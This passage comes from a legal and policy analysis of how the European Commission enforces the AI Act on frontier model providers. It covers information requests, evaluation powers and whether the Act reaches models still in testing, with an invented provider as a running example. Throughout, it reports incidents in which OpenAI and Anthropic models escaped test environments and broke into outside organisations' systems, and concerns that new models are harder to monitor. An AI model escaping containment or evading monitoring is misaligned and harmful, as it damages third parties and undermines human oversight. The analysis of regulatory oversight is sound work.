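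The argument that the Commission depends on AI companies' cooperation is stronger for defensive access, which it has no power to compel. For evaluations, the long wait for Mythos is weak evidence of whether the new powers work, since most of it came before they took effect in August. Mythos 5.1 is a better test, because the Commission had its powers when Anthropic withheld that version, but it announced no attempt to compel access. It may have decided that Mythos 5 was enough for ENISA's work, which would be reasonable. But if the AI Office needed to know how dangerous Mythos 5.1 was, it couldn't learn that from ENISA's tests of the older version.

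## The first requests for information, August to November 2026

As far as the public record shows, the Commission has used its powers over model providers only to ask questions. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent requests for information to roughly 30 companies. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had broken out of their test environments. By early December it had announced no request for access to a model and no proceedings that could end in a fine. Neither the Commission nor the scientific panel had announced a qualified alert.

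### What the August requests covered

Virkkunen said in October that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The AI Office asked how they protect their models and physical infrastructure to prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

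Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The AI Office had an obvious reason to ask, because in July OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had entered three other organisations' systems.

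The Office enclosed guidance on how to carry out external evaluation. Virkkunen told TVN24 and other media that advanced models are getting harder to assess, so testers need a high level of expertise and enough time. The guidance can't add to the duties in the AI Act, but the Office has now told companies in writing what good testing involves, and a company that gave its outside testers only a few days has to explain why.

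The other August requests concerned copyright and the summary of training content that every provider must publish. Euractiv reported that they went to developers that hadn't published the summary or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. Some of these developers may not have to publish a summary yet, because the deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025 is August 2027.

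Accounts differ on how many companies received the copyright questions. Euractiv reported more than 30, but Virkkunen said in October that it was about 20. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, an AFP report from 1 September, gives "more than thirty" as the Commission's figure for both subjects together. Virkkunen's figures, 20 for copyright and ten for the other subject, add up to about that number, so Euractiv's figure is probably the total for both.

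The Commission hasn't published the list of recipients, but Virkkunen has confirmed that it includes OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). In August she said that not all providers had received questions, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. In November she said the safety questions had gone to all the main AI companies. Both statements can be true if the Commission skipped only smaller providers. The chairs of the Code of Practice assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk, so a group of ten could include most of them.

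Sources also disagree about when the requests were sent. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives 24 August, while a law-firm note on Mondaq gives 29 August. The requests must have gone out on the earlier date, because Euractiv was already reporting on them on 26 August. The 29th was a Saturday, and Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, so the law firm probably used the date of her announcement.

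### What a request must contain, and what a bad answer can cost

Under Article 91, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of a request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. It must also state the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The article sets no minimum time for a reply. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for their answers.

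A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request or gives a wrong answer risks the same maximum fine as one that refuses access to its model.

Suppose the Commission asks Ostrel, the invented provider, for every time its model left a test environment in the past year. Ostrel checks its incident log and reports three cases. A month later a hosting company reveals a fourth, which involved a break-in. If the fourth case was in Ostrel's own server records and nobody searched them, its answer was incomplete and probably negligent. If only the hosting company could have noticed the break-in, negligence would be much harder to prove. Ostrel would therefore be wise to describe how it searched and how far back its records go, which would also help the Commission judge how reliable the number is.

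### Are the "simple" requests binding?

Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information", but found them less simple than the title suggests. In EU law, a simple request is usually one that a company can leave unanswered without risking a fine, although any reply must not be misleading. Under competition law and the Digital Services Act, the Commission can ask for information either this way or by formal decision. The AI Act now makes the same distinction for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, as the note on Mondaq explains.

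Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. It obliges the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that doesn't. The August requests were therefore probably binding despite their title. Inside IT also describes the demands on the Chinese companies as binding, drawing on Virkkunen's interview with the German news agency dpa.

In practice the Commission might not immediately fine a company that ignores the first letter. Euractiv reported that the Commission can send a new request if a company doesn't answer, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Article 91 doesn't require a second request, but sending one would be sensible. A company fined for ignoring the August letter could argue that the word "simple" made it think a reply was optional. It could also argue that Article 91 requires the letter to warn about the fines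 for bad answers, but not about the fine for not replying. A second request in the form of a decision would remove both arguments.

The form of a request also affects whether a provider can challenge it in court, because the EU courts annul only acts with binding legal effects. If the Commission treats a simple request as binding when it wants to impose a fine, it can't easily claim that the request is too informal to challenge.

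A dispute over the August safety questions is unlikely to settle this, because every recipient answered them. Virkkunen said on 9 November that they had all replied and that the AI Office was analysing the answers, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It is unclear from her remark whether the companies asked about copyright had replied too.

### The panel's October meeting

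On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on the summer's incidents. According to the European Commission, the panel also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, and the "monitorability" of models. Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing, for example by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts.

After the meeting, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents. This is a smaller role than issuing a qualified alert, but it may have been more useful at this stage, because a single member who understands how agents escape can suggest a good question without the panel majority that an alert needs.

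Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the speech at more length than most reports. She had written almost the same thing on LinkedIn in August, and between the two statements she told a conference that the EU would keep enforcing its rules despite American opposition to international regulation (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026).

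On the day of the Dublin speech, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin, whose outlet hadn't verified the report, Euronews wrote that the AI Office had sent the companies requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

The word "investigating" doesn't mean the Commission had opened formal proceedings. Poor voluntary documents would not have let the Office evaluate a model on the compliance ground, because that ground depends on the answers to a formal request.

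### The follow-up of 6 November

The AI Office sent the companies its specific questions about the incidents on Friday 6 November, and Virkkunen described them to four Portuguese journalists the following Monday. DN reported that the AI Office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. The European Commission later said the first question covered all instances in which models "breached containment", so the companies can't limit their answers to cases that reached the news.

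The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which cites an article by Maximilian Henning in Rapporteur. This matters for future evaluations as well as past incidents. If a model's written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what the model is doing, an API that returns that reasoning will be less useful to evaluators, and the Commission will have a stronger case for access to the model's internals.

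The companies' incident reports had left gaps, and Virkkunen said that the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing. The Commission sent the November questions only to OpenAI and Anthropic, which is a little odd because she also said that other companies had had incidents. The Commission may have wanted to start with the best-known cases, but it may know least about the incidents at the other companies.

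A company could answer honestly that it doesn't know how often its models have escaped. That answer wouldn't be misleading, but it might show that the company has breached Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents and report them. People disagree about whether that duty covers models still in testing.

### Do the questions prepare an evaluation or delay it?

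The August letters were the first information requests under Article 91. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model to check a company's compliance only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The replies to the letters are the first information the Commission can find insufficient, so it couldn't have met this condition for any company before August.

An evaluation would add more on some questions than on others. The table lists what the companies can answer in writing and what evaluators could find out for themselves.

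| Question | What a written answer can show | What an evaluation could add |
|---|---|---|
| How do you protect the model from theft? | Security rules, audits and the number of people who can copy the weights | Whether the protections work, if evaluators get access to the servers |
| What access do outside evaluators get? | Contracts, dates and the versions tested | Whether longer tests with better access give different results |
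| How do you monitor use after release? | A description of the filters and the staff behind them | Whether the filters catch simulated misuse |
| How often have models escaped from tests? | The cases the company knows about | Little about past cases, but a measure of how often a model tries to escape now |
| What have you changed since? | New rules and safeguards | Whether a model can still get past them |
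| Are new models harder to monitor? | The company's own measurements | An independent check of whether a model's written reasoning fits its behaviour |
| What did you train the model on? | The missing summary | Signs that the model learned from particular works, but no full list |

Asking questions first is clearly right for the past incidents, because evaluators can't find out how many escapes happened last summer by testing a model this winter. The missing training summaries don't need an evaluation either, because anyone can see that a company hasn't published one. If the company has no good excuse, the Commission can ask it to comply under Article 93 or start proceedings for a fine. Questions alone may not be enough to assess safeguards and outside testing, because a convincing written answer may describe measures that don't work.

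Requests for information can delay testing by months. The Office sent its November follow-up 74 days after the August letters. If it consulted the Board and sent an access decision after another 74 days, the decision would go out on 19 January 2027. On the same terms as in the Ostrel example, the company would have until 9 February to give access to its model, and 30 working days of testing would end on 23 March, more than eight months after the attack on Hugging Face.

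By then the companies could have replaced the models that their answers describe. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within ten days of the August letters.

The questions would delay an evaluation on the systemic-risk ground only if the Commission chose to wait for the answers.

### The call to use the full range of powers

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) call on the Commission to follow up its information requests with the other measures available, from evaluations to fines and removing models from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them.

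The letter's best argument is that the strictest duties for frontier models depend largely on what companies declare about themselves. The letter therefore asks the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, such as how much computation a company used and what its evaluations found. Virkkunen's own remarks support this request, since asking a company more questions won't reveal what it doesn't know about its agents.

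The letter is less careful about what happened in Europe. According to Uuk's summary, it states that AI systems attacked European IT systems during the summer's incidents, but in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic whether the EU had been affected. The claim may be true, but a court would expect the Commission to establish such facts before it restricted a model.

They also addressed the letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state and government. It can't order the AI Office to evaluate a model, but it could influence the Office's budget, and money is a large part of the problem. Uuk noted that by early October the Commission was already facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

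Before its enforcement powers began, the Commission explained why it would start by asking questions. It called technical talks with providers "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and said it had been receiving information from them since 2025. It expected the talks to make progress because most of the relevant providers had signed the Code of Practice.

Sending ten letters first also costs the Office far less than running one evaluation, and the Office can use the replies to decide which company to test and what to look for. It can rely more on a reply to a formal request than on a friendly conversation, because the Commission can fine a company that misleads it. If Ostrel wrote that its safeguards stop every hospital break-in and evaluators later found that they don't, the Commission could ask whether Ostrel had known.

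The groups' case is strongest for models already on the market, because the Commission can measure what those models can do without first reconstructing last summer's events. The main argument for waiting is then that the Commission has limited staff. That constraint is real, but it is a reason to test one model well rather than wait for every company to answer every question.

### Where enforcement stood in early December

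When Virkkunen told the Portuguese journalists that investigations were possible, she pointed out that several American states were already conducting their own, ECO reported. She also expects more incidents like the Hugging Face attack, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report.

There is little sign that an evaluation was imminent. On 23 November the AI Office briefed the scientific panel on its first enforcement actions, and panel members spent the afternoon working out what their initial work would cover on evaluations and on risks including cyberattacks and loss of control. The European Commission's account of the meeting mentions the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic but no access decision or qualified alert.

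Uuk's summary of the AI Board's 18 November meeting doesn't mention a consultation about an evaluation either. The next meeting will probably be in early March, but Article 92 doesn't require the Office to wait for a meeting, so it could ask for the Board's views in writing before then.

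## The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents: do the powers reach models still in testing?

The Commission can demand access to a model that a company sells in the EU, but probably not to one still in training. The incidents of summer 2026 fall between these two cases because the models were being tested when they broke into other organisations' computers, although at least one was apparently on sale at the time.

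An unnamed Commission official said that the Commission won't apply the AI Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico carries the statement in Italian, and Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* attributes it to Euronews. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to testing at all because of its research exemption.

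The official's position is hard to find in the text of the Act. The Commission has better arguments, which would probably cover several of the models involved without requiring it to prove an escape.

### Which models were already on the market

In July, OpenAI agents in an internal test broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems, Hardwareluxx reports. Both companies told the Commission before they went public. On 31 July, one official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express.

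The Hugging Face attack involved two OpenAI models. The Next Web identifies one as Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, so it was probably on sale. The other was reportedly a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released.

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, in tests going back to April. By the end of July, Opus 4.7 was on general sale, approved partners had Mythos 5, and the internal model was still unreleased. Whether the Act's powers apply may depend on the date of each break-in, because Anthropic could still have been preparing Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 for release at the time.

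All of this happened before 2 August, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence". The duties on systemic risk already applied in July, but a company fined for what it did then could object that the penalty rules did not yet apply. That objection wouldn't stop an evaluation, which measures what a model can do now.

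### The case that the Act doesn't apply

Article 2(8), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". An internal cybersecurity test of an unreleased model is plainly testing. Recital 25, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also applies the exclusion to product-oriented research, so companies as well as universities can rely on it.

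The definition in Article 3(63) leads to the same result, because it excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate only general-purpose AI models, so it cannot evaluate a model that the definition excludes. This applies however dangerous the model is, because the Act's rules on systemic risk cover only general-purpose models.

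A further argument rests on Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope. The Act covers AI systems once a company places them on the market or puts them into service, but it covers general-purpose models only once a company places them on the market. The legislators could have included both events for models too, but they didn't. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, updated May 2026), a chapter for a legal commentary, sets out this argument and then argues against it.

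The AI Act's exclusion for testing also makes sense because good testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and a company might test less if every alarming result gave a regulator access to its unfinished models. Article 2(8) still requires companies to follow other EU law, such as data protection rules, while they test.

Punto Informatico and Hardwareluxx report, without naming any, that legal experts think the Act doesn't apply. The argument is strong for a model that no customer has, but much weaker for Sol, assuming Sol was on sale. Article 2(8) exempts only testing before a model reaches the market, so OpenAI can't take a released model back out of the Act's scope by testing it again.

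### The case that it does

Article 2(8) ends with a limit: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." The Commission could argue that agents attacking a real company's servers are being tested in real-world conditions, whatever the testers intended.

The Act's definition of testing in real-world conditions makes this difficult. Article 3(57) defines it as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data, but OpenAI intended its agents to stay in a closed environment. The detailed rules in Article 60 also concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and were clearly written for planned trials (Springlex, *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions*).

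Even if the limit applied, it would only remove the exclusion. The Commission would still have to show that the company had placed the model on the market.

The official's statement has the same gap. Under Article 3(10), a company makes a model available by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". Hugging Face was the target of an attack, but OpenAI didn't supply it with a model. The official's phrase about affecting the EU market resembles the definition of systemic risk, but that definition applies only to models the Act already covers.

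A better version of the official's argument relies on the word "activity" in Article 2(8). The article excludes testing, and breaking into someone else's servers isn't testing, so the exclusion could end where the break-in begins. But the break-in still wouldn't place the model on the market. Similarly, if a carmaker's prototype crashes through a test track's fence onto a public road, traffic rules apply to it, but the carmaker hasn't put it on sale.

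The effect on the EU may also be harder to prove than the official implied, because Hugging Face is an American platform. Punto Informatico reports that agents attacked European sites too, so the Commission may have better examples.

### Duties that begin before release

The Commission has a stronger argument for the duties that start during development. Providers' duty to notify the Commission under Article 52(1) can start well before release, as soon as "it becomes known" that a model will meet the computing threshold. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks "that may stem from the development" of their models. If Article 2(8) removed everything before release from the Act, these words would have little or no effect, and the EU courts avoid interpretations that make a provision pointless.

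In its answers of March 2025, the European Commission accepted Article 2(8) as the general rule but treated the duties of notification, documentation and risk assessment as applying during development too. It limited this to models "intended for" the market, so a company could argue that the duties don't cover an experimental model it never plans to sell.

The European Commission went further in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It considers that a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* links this starting point to recitals 114 and 115, under which providers must assess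 risks and protect the model throughout its lifecycle.

A provider could accept all of this and still refuse access before release. It could argue that the Commission must wait until the model is released to check how the company assessed risks during development. Article 55 would then still have a purpose, but the Commission couldn't inspect unfinished models. This interpretation fits Article 52 less well, because the deadline for notifying the Commission can pass long before release. However, the Commission only learns from a notification that the model exists. The guidelines don't settle the question, because they don't bind providers or the courts.

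OpenAI and Anthropic are in a more awkward position than most companies because both signed the Code of Practice. In Measure 4.2, signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. The Code can't extend the Act's scope, but the AI Office could reasonably ask how a company made that judgement before a test that ended in a break-in.

### When a company uses its own model

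Companies often use a model themselves before they release it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and he cites METR's finding that the best internal models are on average about two months ahead of the public ones. If the Act did not cover internal use, the Commission would usually evaluate models that the companies had already surpassed.

Pistillo argues that the Act covers much of this use. A model needs tools and access to company data to write software or run experiments, and connecting it to them makes it part of an AI system. Under Article 3(11), supplying a system "for own use in the Union" counts as putting it into service. Recital 97 adds that when a company builds its own model into a system it puts into service, the model should count as placed on the market, which could happen before any customer has seen it.

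Recital 97 exempts a model that a company uses only internally, as long as what the company supplies to others doesn't depend on the model and the use doesn't affect people's rights. But the Commission doesn't extend this exemption to models with systemic risk. Pistillo also points out that the Commission's guidelines give use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market.

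The argument depends heavily on a recital, which can help interpret an article but can't override one. It also departs from ordinary usage, since few people would say that a company had placed a model on the market when only its own staff could use it. Pistillo concedes that defining "placing on the market" so broadly would remove most of the difference between it and "putting into service". He prefers the argument based on building a model into a system, but still describes the question as open.

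A company might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo considers this exemption narrow. He compares it with the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes laboratory experiments using less than a tonne of a substance a year from research aimed at products. By this analogy, the exemption would cover a small model trained to study how deception arises, but not one that helps design the company's next product.

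The comparison is useful but imperfect. Pistillo acknowledges that some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and that a scientific finding may later improve a commercial model. The chemicals law also calls for scientific experiments to take place under controlled conditions, which would make the exemption harder to claim for a model that had escaped from its test. Pistillo wrote before the summer's incidents, however, and doesn't discuss them.

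### Four models, two readings

Suppose Ostrel, the invented provider, has four models, all above the computing threshold or certain to pass it. On a narrow reading, the Act covers a model only once Ostrel supplies it to someone else in the EU for ordinary use. On a broad reading, the Act covers a model from the start of training, and internal use can count as placing it on the market. The table shows whether the Commission could demand access to each model under Article 92.

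| Model | Narrow reading | Broad reading | More likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in training | No | Possibly, to check duties that apply during development | No |
| Used only by Ostrel's staff | No | Yes, if staff in the EU use it | Uncertain |
| Released to selected partners | Yes, if a partner in the EU uses it for its own work | Yes, and perhaps earlier if Ostrel's EU staff use it | Yes, if a partner in the EU uses it for its own work |
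| New version of a model already sold | No, until Ostrel releases it | Yes, if it comes from the same pre-training run | Probably yes, if it comes from the same pre-training run |

Ostrel is three months into training a new model and has notified the Commission. On the broad reading, the AI Office could ask how Ostrel is assessing the risks and, if the answers were insufficient, seek access to the model to check compliance. But Article 92 gives access to a "general-purpose AI model", and the definition of that term in Article 3(63), which the guidelines can't change, excludes a model that Ostrel is using only for development.

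Under the official's position, the Commission could demand access if the half-trained model escaped and attacked a Belgian hospital. It would have a good practical reason to do so, but the attack would not change the wording of Article 3(63).

**A model used only by staff.** Ostrel has finished another model, and 2,000 of its engineers, 150 of them in Dublin, use it every day to write the software it sells. This use isn't research or prototyping and is arguably essential to Ostrel's products, so the Commission would have a reasonable case for evaluating the model. The case would be much weaker if Ostrel switched the model off in Dublin, because Article 3(11) requires use in the EU. A company could therefore avoid evaluation of its best internal model fairly easily.

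**A model released to selected partners.** Ostrel gives a third model to 40 organisations, including a German bank that uses it to find flaws in the bank's software. Article 3(10) sets no minimum number of customers and applies even if the model is free, so a small release can place a model on the market. If all the partners were American and used the model only in the United States, Ostrel wouldn't have supplied it in the EU. Ostrel could also argue that a partner was only helping to test the model, which would be convincing for an outside evaluator with three weeks' access but not for a bank that relies on the model in its daily work.

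The same analysis applies to Claude Mythos 5. By September, ENISA was testing the model under an agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic could argue that it gave a public agency access outside any commercial activity, although not charging for access wouldn't prove this. The Commission could also point to Fable 5, the version for the general public. If Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came from the same pre-training run, they would be one model under the guidelines, and Anthropic would have placed it on the market when it first offered Fable 5 in the EU.

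Ostrel continues training a model it already sells, and the new version is much better at hacking. Orrick explains that, under the guidelines, a provider's later work on a model, including fine-tuning after release, never creates a new model. The new version would legally already be on the market, so Ostrel couldn't rely on Article 2(8) while testing it.

Ostrel would answer that nobody outside the company has received this version. It could add that, under general EU product law, a manufacturer places each item on the market separately, even when items are of the same type. But companies benefit from the Commission's approach, because it lets them update one set of documents instead of writing a new set for each version. A provider that treated several versions as one model in its paperwork would find it hard to call them different models when the Commission asked for access.

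If the new version came from a fresh pre-training run, it would be a new model even if Ostrel sold it under the old name. The public usually can't tell whether there was a fresh run. The Commission can ask, and whether it gets access before or after release could depend on the answer.

### Can the Commission evaluate a model "before release"?

Article 92 doesn't mention release. It applies to general-purpose AI models, and the definition excludes models that a company is still using only for research and development. Some press coverage made the power sound simpler, such as the summary of Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, which states that the Commission "can evaluate models before release".

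The claim is partly right if "release" means a launch to the general public. The Commission can probably demand access to a model available only to selected partners in the EU, or to an unreleased version of a model already on sale. The claim is wrong as a general statement, and it could mislead readers into thinking that the EU checks models before companies may sell them. The Act doesn't make providers wait for an evaluation or the Commission's approval before a launch.

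The powers can still reach some testing, because companies keep testing their models after they go on sale and Article 2(8) doesn't exclude those tests.

### What a court would have to decide

The EU courts don't appear to have interpreted Article 2(8) yet. They could have to do so if the Commission ordered access to an unreleased model and the provider challenged the decision. Depending on the model, the judges would have to answer some of these questions:

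- Does the exclusion still protect a test once a model has reached other people's computers?
- Does a company place a model on the market when its own staff use it as part of an AI system?
- Are an unreleased version and the version on sale the same model?
- Do duties that begin during development allow access during development, or only a check after release?

A provider would stress legal certainty. Refusing access can lead to a very large fine, and EU law requires penalties to rest on clear rules, not on an unnamed official's remark to a journalist. The Commission would stress the Act's purpose, since an AI system can escape human control before the provider sells it. A court would probably be more willing to accept that two versions are the same model than that an escape places a model on the market, because the first argument fits the Act's wording and the second relies on a rule the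 Act doesn't contain.

The Commission would also need facts that only the company has, such as which version carried out the attack, whether it was on sale that day and whether staff in the EU were using it. A company could object that the Act doesn't cover questions about a pre-release test either, but that objection would be weak if the model is now on sale. If a test in April showed that the model could break into real companies, the result would be relevant to whether the provider dealt with that risk before selling the model in June.

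The Commission could avoid most of this dispute by choosing a model that is already on the EU market. To learn how readily OpenAI's models try to leave a test environment, it could order access to Sol, if OpenAI still offers it, or to Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra. It would have to establish the harder point, that its powers reach models still in testing, only if it wanted to examine a new model before anyone outside the company could use it.
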